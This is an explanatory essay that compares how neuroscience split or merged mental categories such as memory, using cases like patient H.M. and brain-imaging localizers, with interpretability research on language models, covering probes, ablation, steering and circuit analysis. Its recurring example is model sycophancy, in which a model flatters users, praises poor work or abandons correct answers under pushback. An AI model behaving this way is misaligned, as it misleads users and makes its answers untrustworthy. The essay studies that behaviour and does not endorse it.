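# Lessons from neuroscience's revision of mental categories for the vocabulary of machine learning

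## What a cognitive ontology is and why machine learning faces the same question

Brain scientists took many of their technical terms, such as memory, attention and emotion, from everyday speech, and mostly began by assuming that each term names one thing. That assumption may be wrong for memory. In ordinary English, holding a phone number in mind for ten seconds, recalling last summer's holiday and still knowing how to ride a bicycle all count as remembering, but this usage is poor evidence that the brain does the same thing in all three cases. Dražil (2022), in *Lidová psychologie v současné neurovědě*, a Czech survey of the debate, cites Jacqueline Sullivan's complaint that researchers study entirely different things under the same name, memory included.

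Researchers who study large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots, are in a similar position with *sycophancy*. They use the word when a model endorses a user's mistaken opinion, when it praises poor work, and when it gives up a correct answer because the user objected. In a person, these behaviors would suggest a single trait, an eagerness to please, but in a model they could come from one internal mechanism, from several, or from whatever also produces ordinary politeness. This matters in practice because a developer who trains a model to stop flattering users would like to know whether it will also stop giving up correct answers.

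That hope depends on sycophancy being a *kind*, a category whose members share enough causes or mechanisms that findings about some carry over to others. In *Cognitive Ontology*, Khalidi (2023) follows the nineteenth-century philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, who held that scientists classify things in order to make general statements about them. He adds that these statements hold because the properties of a kind are causally linked. He dislikes the phrase "natural kind", partly because it makes it easy to dismiss categories of artificial things, and his examples include artificially intelligent systems.

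A *folk category* is a mental category taken from everyday speech, such as memory or fear. A *construct* is a capacity that researchers posit and measure only indirectly, through tasks. For example, psychologists infer working memory by observing people repeat lists of digits.

### Three senses of "cognitive ontology"

A cognitive ontology is a proposal about which mental capacities and processes exist and how they are related. Klein (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Ontology*, gives the example of a theory that people decode written words by two routes, one that looks up whole words and one that works through their sounds. Accepting this theory means accepting that two processes exist and that both are part of a larger process of reading.

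Klein distinguishes three senses of the phrase, following Janssen, Klein and Slors (2017), *What is a cognitive ontology, anyway?* The first, given above, concerns what exists. The second comes from data science, where an ontology is an agreed set of terms. If some laboratories call a patch of visual cortex "V5" and others call it "MT", nobody can easily pool their results, even though no one disagrees about the brain. The third is more abstract and used mostly by philosophers. It concerns the types of thing a theory may contain, such as processes or states, and innate modules or learned associations.

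All three questions arise for language models. Researchers can ask whether sycophancy is a single thing, whether two laboratories that report a sycophancy score have measured the same behaviour, and whether the right explanation will mention traits at all. Khalidi doubts that "ontology" is ambiguous across disciplines and sees mainly differences of emphasis. The distinction is still useful because agreement on terms can be mistaken for a discovery. Researchers could agree on a standard definition of sycophancy without learning anything more about what produces it. Below, "cognitive ontology" always has the first sense, a proposal about what exists.

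### Price and Friston's challenge

The modern debate largely dates from 2005, when the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston published *Functional Ontologies for Cognition*. Their evidence came from brain imaging, which shows where activity differs between tasks. Klein reports that naming a picture, telling braille patterns apart and deciding whether two words rhyme all activate the same regions, though psychologists would never class them as the same process. Conversely, what should be instances of one process can occur with activity in quite different regions.

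Their main example was the left posterior lateral fusiform, a region on the underside of the brain. An earlier team had found it more active when people looked at words than when they looked at checkerboards, and had concluded that its function was to identify the visual form of words. But "word area" is a poor description of the region, because it also responded in the other comparisons that Klein (2012) lists in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*. It was more active when people named pictures than when they read the names of objects, when they decided how to act on an object than when they judged its size, and when they read braille words than when they read braille nonsense. It also responded when people named patches of colour.

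Price and Friston wanted an ontology with a one-to-one mapping, in which function predicts structure and structure predicts function. But as Dewhurst explains in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, imaging studies typically find that one function activates many structures, that one structure takes part in many functions, or both. Researchers call the combined case a *many-to-many mapping*. The more recent *How to build a cognitive ontology* still lists such mappings among the major obstacles, because they make it hard to infer which capacity a given set of neural data explains.

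Price and Friston's remedy was to describe the fusiform region more generally, as performing "sensorimotor integration". Klein illustrates the idea with a software routine that performs a Fourier transform. The routine converts signals into frequencies, and this general description covers two seemingly different jobs, helping one program compress images and another separate audio channels.

But nearly the whole cortex integrates sensation and movement at some level of description. Klein objects that the new label cannot explain why reading engages this region rather than another, and that it is compatible with almost any theory of reading. He would rather keep specific descriptions and tie them to the network a region is working in at the time. Others question whether mental categories need to map one-to-one onto brain regions. For example, a tennis forehand is a good category for a coach,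 even though no one expects to find a forehand area in the brain.

A thought experiment by the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, which Dražil retells, suggests that the correlations found in brain imaging give little support to the old mental categories. Suppose the phrenologists of the nineteenth century, who assigned mental faculties to parts of the brain, had owned modern scanners. They would have designed experiments around their own list of faculties, and they would almost certainly have found regions that became active whenever a person exercised one of them, even though the list was wrong.

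### Five verdicts on a term

Researchers can respond to evidence about a category in five ways. They may *keep* the term because it picks out something that behaves as a unit. They may *split* it into several, as they did with memory, or *merge* it with others that turn out to be the same. They may *replace* it with a term that draws the boundaries differently, as Price and Friston did with their fusiform region. Or they may *drop* it without replacing it.

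The same data can support dropping one category or merging several, depending on which comparison the reader finds most telling. In 2010 Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues pooled published imaging results on "cognitive control", the capacity to keep one's behaviour in line with a goal, and on narrower constructs such as working memory, response inhibition and task switching. They then tested how well a statistical classifier could tell the constructs apart from brain activity alone. Klein emphasises that the classifier did badly on task switching and takes this as a reason to consider deleting it. Dewhurst describes the data on task switching as unclear and emphasises instead that cognitive control, response inhibition and working memory may together make up one function.

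The most extreme response is to drop nearly all of our everyday mental categories. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that common-sense psychology is a radically false theory that a finished neuroscience will displace, a position he called *eliminative materialism*. His argument depends heavily on the claim that common-sense psychology is a theory. People explain one another with rough laws, such as that someone who fears an outcome wants it not to happen, and the words "fear" and "want" get their meaning from their place in these laws. If the laws are wrong enough, the words may refer to nothing, just as there turned out to be no sphere of stars turning daily around the earth.

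Churchland gave three reasons for expecting that outcome. First, common-sense psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, learning or how memory retrieves what is relevant. Second, it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and people apply it to fewer things now that they no longer explain the wind by its anger. Third, its fit with neighbouring sciences such as evolutionary theory and neuroscience is doubtful. He conceded that large explanatory failures alone do not make a theory false. He also granted that people predict one another remarkably well with these concepts, which remains the best argument against his view.

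Few participants in the present debate go so far. Dražil distinguishes Churchland's wholesale version from a weaker one, in which science may revise everyday categories piece by piece and need not defer to them. Dewhurst thinks even the weaker version doesn't threaten everyday terms. He argues that they describe what whole persons are disposed to do and were never hypotheses about the underlying mechanisms, so new findings about those mechanisms don't undermine them. Anyone who uses "sycophancy" purely as a name for behaviour can make a similar defence, unless they also predict that one fix will eliminate every form of it.

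### What researchers can observe and change inside a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen, and each layer adds an adjustment computed from that list and the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the numbers the model computes internally while processing a particular input, and anyone with full access to the model can record all of them.

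Suppose a researcher has a thousand conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer, and the model gives in in half of them. At a chosen layer, each conversation yields an activation vector $h$ of perhaps 4,000 numbers, or a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. The researcher averages the vectors from the conversations where the model gave in and subtracts the average of the others. The difference is a *direction* $v$, meaning a pattern across the activations, treated as a line in their space, that is associated with some concept or behaviour.

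Several tools build on this.

- A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations. A typical one computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, a weighted sum of the activations squeezed into a probability between 0 and 1. If it works on new conversations, the activations carry information about the property. The model may make no use of that information, and the probe may have latched on to something else, such as the user's angry tone.
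- *Ablation* means disabling part of a model to see what changes in its behaviour. The researcher can set a component's output to zero, or remove a single direction by computing $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length one. If the model then stops giving way, the direction mattered. If it also stops producing sensible sentences, the result means much less.
- *Steering* adds a direction instead: $h' = h + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it.

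All of these start from a label that a person has chosen, but a *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations $h$ as a small number of active features drawn from a large learned set. In a common version, it computes features $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and reconstructs the activations as $\hat{h} = Df + c$. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero on any given input. Someone then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and names the feature, which reintroduces everyday vocabulary.

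Poldrack's example of the phrenologists also applies to machine learning. A researcher who sorts conversations by almost any consistent label, good or bad, can train a probe on it and will quite likely find a direction that correlates with it. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the label marks a kind. Ablation and steering are harder tests because they can show whether behaviours that share a name also change together.

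### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976, well before any of these tools existed, Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", his term for program names borrowed from mental abilities. He wrote that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question until he proves otherwise, and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott thought the programmer should call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021) quotes the passage at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009), a short appreciation that shares its title with McDermott's paper, notes that McDermott admitted to the faults he was mocking.

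Mitchell makes the same complaint about the names of tests. When programs beat the human score on benchmarks with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their names, headlines announced that computers now read better than people, a conclusion that relied heavily on those names. She rejects the defence that such words are harmless shorthand among experts, because they mislead the public and can also shape how the experts themselves think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar charge from Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, that talk of a model's "reasoning" has led even specialists to overestimate systems and pursue questionable lines of research.

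Computer science papers increasingly describe language models in human terms. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) used a small language model to check whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of words such as "model" or "system" in paper abstracts. Among abstracts about large language models, the share with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. In a separate archive of language-processing research, papers on interpretability, which study the inner workings of models, had some of the highest rates. The measure detects human-sounding phrasing but not whether that phrasing is apt. Ibrahim and Cheng ask researchers to develop other ways of thinking alongside human comparisons, not to ban them, and count the description of sycophancy and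 deception among the cases where such comparisons have been useful.

McDermott's programmer had written the loop himself and could look up what it did. A language model's directions and features form during training rather than being written by hand, and researchers find them afterwards and guess at names. Their position is closer to that of Price and Friston, who considered a brain region that responds to words, pictures and braille. A neutral label such as "G0034" is a sound start for these researchers too, but they have nothing to test without a hypothesis about what a feature does.

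The next sections cover the kinds of evidence neuroscientists have used to assess their categories: brain damage, imaging, expert catalogues such as the Cognitive Atlas, task batteries and clustering. They compare each with the matching work on language models. Later sections cover the dispute over whether mechanisms can settle questions about categories at all, and the differences between models and brains that strengthen or weaken the comparison.

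## Brain damage and the division of memory

Memory is the everyday mental category that neuroscientists have divided most successfully. Yet *A little history goes a long way* recounts that in the first half of the twentieth century most of them believed memory was spread widely through the brain, because the psychologist Karl Lashley had found that memory loss depended more on how much cortex was missing than on which part. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) adds that they also thought memory was integrated with perception and intellect. Both ideas lost ground because of one patient, H.M.

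### Patient H.M.

H.M., an American factory worker, had such severe epilepsy by age 27 that he could no longer work. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, in an openly experimental attempt to control the seizures. The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. could not recognise the hospital staff or find the bathroom. At home he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day and reread the same magazines without finding them familiar. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of the psychologist Brenda Milner, he could not remember eating it.

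Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, reported that H.M.'s IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but that he scored 67 on a standard memory scale where 100 is average. They also examined nine other patients, most of them psychiatric patients who had undergone similar operations. Everyone who had lost part of the hippocampus on both sides had some memory impairment. A woman whose operation had stopped short of the hippocampus scored 125 on the memory scale, and another who had lost it on only one side had no lasting impairment. One patient, a doctor, forgot as badly as H.M. although his removal extended 5.5 cm and H.M.'s was estimated at 8 cm. Brain scans decades later showed, as Squire reports, that H.M.'s removal extended only a little more than 5 cm, so the discrepancy between the two cases was smaller than it had seemed.

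The loss also affected some kinds of memory more than others. H.M. could repeat six or seven digits, and he once kept a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by rehearsing it constantly, though he forgot the whole episode when his attention shifted. His memories of early life seemed normal.

The most surprising result came in 1962, when Milner asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror, which is awkward for anyone at first. He improved over ten trials and kept the skill across three days, but at the end he did not remember having done the task before. In an abstract for a meeting of the scientific society AAAS (2013), Milner recalled that he had learned at a normal rate, but her original report gave no results for healthy people. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) found in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing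 skill in Alzheimer's disease* that their patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease learned and retained mirror tracing as well as healthy volunteers did, and that H.M. kept the skill for a year.

### From drawing to reading

Researchers once assumed that amnesia impaired all memory except movement skills. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire tested a perceptual skill, reading mirror-reversed words. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment. Four of the eight patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, an amnesia caused by vitamin B1 deficiency and usually linked to alcoholism. Three had amnesia after electroconvulsive therapy, and one had another brain injury. The patients and six healthy people read aloud cards showing three reversed nouns each, on three consecutive days and again 13 weeks later. Half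 of the cards were repeated, and the rest were always new.

On new cards, readers can speed up only by getting better at reading reversed print. The patients improved at the same rate as the healthy group and still had the skill after 13 weeks. On repeated cards, remembering the words also helps, and the patients gained less. They were also poor at recognising which words they had read. Cohen and Squire proposed two broad classes of knowledge. *Declarative* knowledge is conscious knowledge of facts and events, while *procedural* knowledge is skill that builds up with practice and is hard to put into words.

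### What a dissociation proves

A *dissociation* is a result in which damage impairs performance on one task and spares it on another. H.M.'s mirror drawing is a single dissociation, since he learned the skill but could not recall the sessions. This does not establish that the two rely on different processes, because recall may just be harder. Suppose that both use the same resource, and that recalling a session takes 80 units of it while learning mirror drawing takes 40. A patient left with 60 units will fail at the first and manage the second. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, which concerns experiments that disrupt the brain with magnetic pulses, adds that one task may be a less sensitive measure than the other.

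A *double dissociation* adds a second patient or group with the opposite pattern. Martone and colleagues found one in 1984, again using mirror reading. According to Oudman and colleagues, eight Korsakoff patients learned the skill at a normal rate but did not recognise the words afterwards. Ten patients with Huntington's disease, which damages the basal ganglia deep in the brain, recognised the words but did not learn the skill normally.

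A single resource cannot explain both results. Let $r$ be the amount a patient has left, $f(r)$ the skill score and $g(r)$ the recognition score, and assume that neither score falls as $r$ grows. The Korsakoff patients did better than the Huntington's patients on the skill, so $f(r_K) > f(r_H)$, which requires $r_K > r_H$. They did worse on recognition, so $g(r_K) < g(r_H)$, which requires $r_K < r_H$, a contradiction. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a general proof along these lines. The argument requires only that the Korsakoff patients be better at mirror reading than the Huntington's patients, not that they be perfectly normal at it. It is therefore compatible with the conclusion of Oudman and colleagues, elsewhere in their review, that Korsakoff patients need extra practice.

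The proof depends on its assumption, because if more of the resource helped with one task and hindered the other, that resource alone could produce the crossed pattern. Kadlec and van Rooij therefore favour a stricter test, the *reversed association*, in which scores on two tasks rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. That pattern implies at least two processes.

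However, two processes need not depend on two separate parts of the brain. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies argues that inferring separate modules from a double dissociation is an inference to the best explanation, so other explanations remain possible. Researchers have produced double dissociations by damaging simulated neural networks that had no strongly separate components, and *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites this work in support of explanations based on whole networks. Likewise, a double dissociation produced by ablating parts of a language model doesn't prove that the model has separate modules.

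The conventional statistical criterion for a dissociation can also mislead. Clinicians have declared a dissociation when a patient scores below the normal range on one task and within it on another, so a patient just under the cutoff on one and just over it on the other can qualify. In the simulations in *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case*, healthy people often met this criterion. Errors became much rarer when the gap between the two scores also had to be unusual.

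### The taxonomy and its predictions

Researchers soon found further kinds of learning that survive amnesia, so two classes were too few. They introduced *nondeclarative memory* as an umbrella term for all of these kinds. The resulting scheme, with the structures that matter most for each kind, is roughly as follows.

| Kind of memory | Example | Main structures |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative: episodic | Recalling last summer's holiday | Medial temporal lobe |
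| Declarative: semantic | Knowing the capital of France | Medial temporal lobe |
| Nondeclarative: skills and habits | Mirror drawing | Basal ganglia |
| Nondeclarative: simple conditioning | Blinking at a tone that used to precede a puff of air | Cerebellum |
| Nondeclarative: emotional learning | Tensing at a sound that used to precede a shock | Amygdala |
| Nondeclarative: priming and perceptual learning | Identifying a word faster after seeing it recently | Neocortex |

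Of the two categories in the table, declarative memory is the better one. It is arguably a natural kind, since its members fail together after damage to one brain system. Nondeclarative memory groups the forms of memory that are left over, so a finding about conditioning gives little reason to expect the same of priming.

Even so, the scheme was useful because it predicted what new patients would be able to learn. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 people with amnesia, 15 with damage to the medial temporal lobe and 13 with damage to the basal forebrain, on keeping a stylus in contact with a moving target. All 28 learned normally. One of their patients, known as Boswell, had among the most severe impairments of declarative learning on record, yet he acquired and retained motor skills as well as healthy people did. The prediction also held for tasks unlike drawing, such as artificial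 grammar learning, in which people pick up the rules behind strings of letters without being able to state them. Hamann (1995) lists this among the abilities that amnesia spares. Oudman and colleagues conclude that training based on procedures can give Korsakoff patients back some independence.

The prediction that amnesic patients would learn new skills normally sometimes failed. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs without ever putting a larger one on a smaller one. Researchers long regarded it as a test of skill learning, but in a study that Oudman and colleagues review, amnesic patients did not improve with practice as healthy people did. Solving the puzzle also takes planning, and probably some memory of what one has already tried, so people do not necessarily solve a task by procedural means just because researchers call it procedural.

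The distinction between episodic and semantic memory is based on different patients. *Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., who suffered a head injury in a motorcycle accident in 1981 and could not re-experience any event from his life, but kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident. Some researchers infer that memories of personal events always depend on the hippocampus, while memories of facts become independent of it. In his memoir, Squire (2020) disagrees. His patients with damage apparently limited to the hippocampus could not recall news events from the last few years before their amnesia but remembered older ones. Patients with similar damage also kept personal memories from long ago. He attributes K.C.'s much greater loss to widespread damage beyond the hippocampus.

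### Later challenges

The revision continued after memory was divided into declarative and nondeclarative. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, object that H.M. received and used spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task, so his performance was never pure skill. The instructions alone would have helped him equally each day, so they don't explain why he was better on the third day than on the first. But his use of them does count against equating skill with procedural memory and knowledge with declarative memory. The case of L.S.J., described in an abstract included in Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*, also counts against this. She lost a lot of factual knowledge, such as which artist made a famous work, but kept facts tied to her former skills in art, music, flying and driving.

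In 2010 the neuroscientist Katharina Henke proposed classifying memory by how the brain processes information rather than by whether the memory is conscious, citing evidence that people can form new associations through the hippocampus without being aware of them. Her scheme has three modes of processing. The first rapidly stores flexible associations, such as who sat where at dinner. The second slowly builds rigid associations, including habits, conditioning and much general knowledge. The third rapidly stores single items, which produces priming and the feeling that something is familiar. The scheme moves semantic memory from the group it shared with episodic memory to the one that includes skills, rather than subdividing the existing groups.

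Episodic memory may also need to be merged with a category outside memory. K.C. could neither relive nor imagine personal events. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian holds that remembering is a way of imagining the past, which would make episodic memory part of a broader capacity to construct events. Sen Cheng and Markus Werning argued in 2016 that episodic memory is a natural kind in its own right, because it represents a sequence of events that the person experienced and has its own mechanisms in the hippocampus. The two views differ on whether the link to a past experience affects the mechanism or only the accuracy of the result. K.C.'s case cannot settle this, because his injury was extensive enough to have damaged two separate capacities.

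Researchers disagree even about what counts as memory. Finding the word "cow" means retrieving something learned, so it could count as remembering. Researchers have usually kept language and memory apart, partly because some patients lose one and keep the other. H.M.'s vocabulary and grammar, for instance, stayed largely normal. *Language and/or memory* (Piai, Madan and Francken, 2025) gathers evidence against this separation. Three people with hippocampal damage named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people did. People with primary progressive aphasia, a disease that affects language first, do worse than healthy people on tests of episodic memory. This is true of tests that use pictures as well as those that use words, so difficulty with language doesn't fully explain the result. Brain rhythms also change in similar ways when people retrieve a word and when they recognise something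 they saw earlier. In both cases, slow rhythms strengthen in the medial temporal lobe and faster ones weaken elsewhere.

Piai and colleagues first conclude from these recordings that word retrieval and episodic retrieval use the same neural infrastructure, and then question that conclusion. Language might be the same as memory, a kind of memory, a part of it, dependent on it, intertwined with it or merely influenced by it, and similar rhythms are compatible with most or all of these relations. When they polled the audience at a 2024 workshop on cognitive neuropsychology, most respondents rejected overlap between active brain regions as a good criterion for treating language and memory as one domain, and most rejected joint impairment too. The poll was informal, but the doubt about joint impairment is sound, because one injury can damage two neighbouring systems.

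### Why the division held

The evidence for dividing memory was stronger than any in the dispute over language. H.M.'s memory impairment spared his intellect and was severe enough to be clear without subtle statistics. Mirror reading then separated skill from recognition within a single task. Amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words but had trouble recognizing the words they had read, while patients with Huntington's disease showed the reverse pattern.

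Animal research independently supported this division, though early results seemed to contradict the findings from H.M. Squire recounts that Scoville performed H.M.'s operation on monkeys and that they could still learn tasks H.M. could not. In one of these tasks, the monkey learns over hundreds of trials which object to choose. Researchers eventually explained this result by distinguishing habits from declarative memory. Monkeys learn the task as a habit, through the basal ganglia, while humans approach a similar task differently. When researchers switched to a test in which the monkey sees an object once and must later choose an unfamiliar object over it, the operation caused a severe impairment.

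It took longer to establish which brain damage caused the amnesia. According to a rival proposal in 1978, the cause was damage to nerve fibres just above the hippocampus, and Squire admits that his own case was less solid than he had thought. Over the following decade, researchers used experiments on monkeys and studies of brain anatomy to trace the impairment to the hippocampus and the cortex next to it. Brain scans and post-mortem examinations of patients later showed how the extent of the damage affected the severity of the memory loss.

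Ordinary speakers could also keep using the word "memory" much as they had before the change. Squire equates declarative memory with the everyday meaning of the word. The match is imperfect, since people also speak of remembering how to ride a bicycle, but it let researchers keep the old word for its central cases and give new names to the rest.

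## Splitting a category by intervening on a language model

Neurologists can't control the extent of brain damage in patients like K.C., and decades passed before scans showed exactly what H.M. had lost. Researchers with full access to a language model can disable any part of it, give the damaged and intact versions the same test, and then undo the damage. They can therefore produce dissociations almost at will, and have done so to look for a separate language system in models and to ask whether sycophancy is one thing. The results are harder to interpret than the ease of these experiments suggests.

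### The search for a language network

In brain imaging, a *functional localizer* is a pair of tasks that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the capacity a researcher wants to find. To find language, neuroscientists scan volunteers' brains while they read sentences and lists of made-up words. Regions that only process letters respond equally to both, so the comparison excludes them. Many neuroscientists call the regions that respond more to sentences the language network. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) summarises this research as showing that these regions respond equally to grammar and word meaning but are distinct from those that respond to mathematics, music and computer code. Some neuroscientists dispute this picture.

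In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same contrast to 18 language models. They gave each model sentences and lists of non-words and recorded the activation of every *unit*, meaning one of the numbers in a layer's output. Researchers usually rank units in such work by a t statistic, $t = (\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}_N) / \sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}$. Here $\bar{x}_S$ and $\bar{x}_N$ are the unit's average activations on sentences and non-words, $s^2$ is the variance in each condition and $n$ is the number of examples. A high value means the unit reliably responds more to sentences.

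AlKhamissi and colleagues then set the highest-ranking units to zero. This hurt the models' performance on language tests more than zeroing the same number of other units did. The selected units also predicted recordings from human brains better than randomly chosen ones did. In an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the team worked, the researchers compare the result to a stroke that severely impairs language and leaves everything else intact.

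Hanna and colleagues doubt that such experiments have found a language network. A unit's activation is seldom exactly zero, so setting it to zero puts the model in a state its training didn't prepare it for, and that alone may lower performance. They add that a few units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even rounding these outliers can ruin a model. If the localizer happened to select them, zeroing them would damage the model's language whether or not they were specific to language. A random sample of units would probably contain too few outliers for a fair comparison.

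The point about zeroing is stronger than the point about outliers. A t statistic divides by the spread of a unit's values, so multiplying all of those values by 20 doesn't change it. Large values alone therefore don't raise a unit's rank. An outlier would still rank highly if its values differed reliably between sentences and word lists, but we can't determine from the drop in performance whether this happened.

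### Comparing circuits instead

Hanna and colleagues replaced the localizer with a search for *circuits*. A circuit is a small part of a model that can do a task even when the rest of the model works from misleading input. For example, a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", and does the reverse after "The key on the cabinet". The researchers run the model on the first phrase but replace the activations outside the proposed circuit with ones recorded on the second. If the model still gives "are" the higher probability, the circuit is sufficient for the task.

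The circuit's *faithfulness* measures this. It is $F = (m_C - m_\emptyset)/(m - m_\emptyset)$, where $m$ is the whole model's performance, $m_\emptyset$ is its performance when all of it receives the misleading input, and $m_C$ is its performance when only the circuit receives the right input. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, which typically contained about 1% to 3% of the model's connections. The inserted activations disturb the model less than zeros do, because the model produces them on similar phrases.

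They did this for ten tasks in five models of two to eight billion parameters. Five of the tasks tested *formal* competence, which is getting the form of language right, such as making verbs agree or forming the plural of an invented word. The other five tested *functional* competence, which is using language to reason or recall facts, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which box holds an apple. They measured the overlap between each pair of circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. They also measured *cross-task faithfulness*, the share of performance on one task that the circuit for another can recover.

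| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

If models had a language network like the one neuroscientists report in the brain, circuits for formal tasks should share most of their connections. They share few, hardly more than a formal circuit shares with a functional one. Cross-task faithfulness gives the idea more support. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks fell into one cluster, and the division became clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components or individual neurons.

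They consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. But by this measure, a typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the performance on another formal task. Someone who knew how a model makes verbs agree would still know little about how it forms plurals, so formal competence is at best a weak kind.

### Localizers for social and mathematical reasoning

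The localizer has worked less well outside language. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested it on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Two of them had worked on the original study. To find units for *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, they contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about photographs that no longer match the scene. For mathematics, they contrasted hard sums with easy ones. They then zeroed the 1% of units that ranked highest and compared the effect with that of zeroing the least active 1% or random sets of the same size.

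Losing the highest-ranking units did not hurt performance significantly more than losing the others. On one mathematics benchmark, losing the least active units hurt performance most. Even more strangely, on all three theory-of-mind tests, losing the units from the mathematics localizer hurt performance more than losing those from the theory-of-mind localizer. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using broader sets of stories and problems, and their contrasts were certainly narrow.

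A deeper problem may be that a localizer subtracts out whatever both conditions share, which may be indispensable. A component that contributes equally to hard and easy sums would not show up in the contrast, yet the model might be unable to do either without it. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit they examined included all of the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately.

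In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of 1,400 items to consider whether two categories should be merged. They asked whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with *pragmatics*, the ability to work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model must say where Tom will look first. A control story is about an outdated bus timetable, which contains false information but involves nobody's beliefs.

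Zeroing up to 1% of the units in 20 models lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and lowered them more than zeroing the least responsive units did. Scores on basic language tests showed no clear drop. However, the drop in pragmatics was not clearly larger than the drop in basic language. The estimated difference was 0.17 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.41. As with single patients, a clear impairment on one task and an unclear one on another is weak evidence of a dissociation unless the difference between them is also reliable.

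The units may also do something more general than reasoning about minds. Zeroing them harmed *entity tracking*, the ability to follow where each object is, about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. The story about Tom's keys requires this ability. The localizer built from irony and deceit should have been especially relevant to pragmatics, but zeroing the units it selected did no more harm than zeroing the comparison units. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and list zeroing among its limitations.

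### Why an ablation effect need not reveal a function

Biologists have had a similar problem with living brains. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced a brain region called Nif in zebra finches. This badly disrupted the birds' courtship songs, which suggests that Nif helps to produce them. But after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers by itself.

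Otchy and colleagues traced the discrepancy to HVC, another song region, which receives signals from Nif. Suddenly silencing Nif disturbed HVC so much that HVC could not function properly. After a permanent lesion to Nif, HVC's activity recovered within days and the song returned. They concluded that a change in behaviour after a sudden intervention may reflect the disturbance of other regions rather than the function of the silenced region. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised that temporary and permanent interventions had different effects. He thought that any manipulation might show only part of the picture.

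Recovery can also be misleading. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques in animals, describes two brain regions that can each trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Permanent damage to either region impairs these movements only briefly, while damage to both impairs them permanently. Someone who destroyed only the frontal eye field and waited might wrongly conclude that it plays no part. The finches' recovery doesn't show that Nif is useless, either. *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird* notes that inactivating Nif in young birds that are still learning returns their song to an earlier, more primitive stage.

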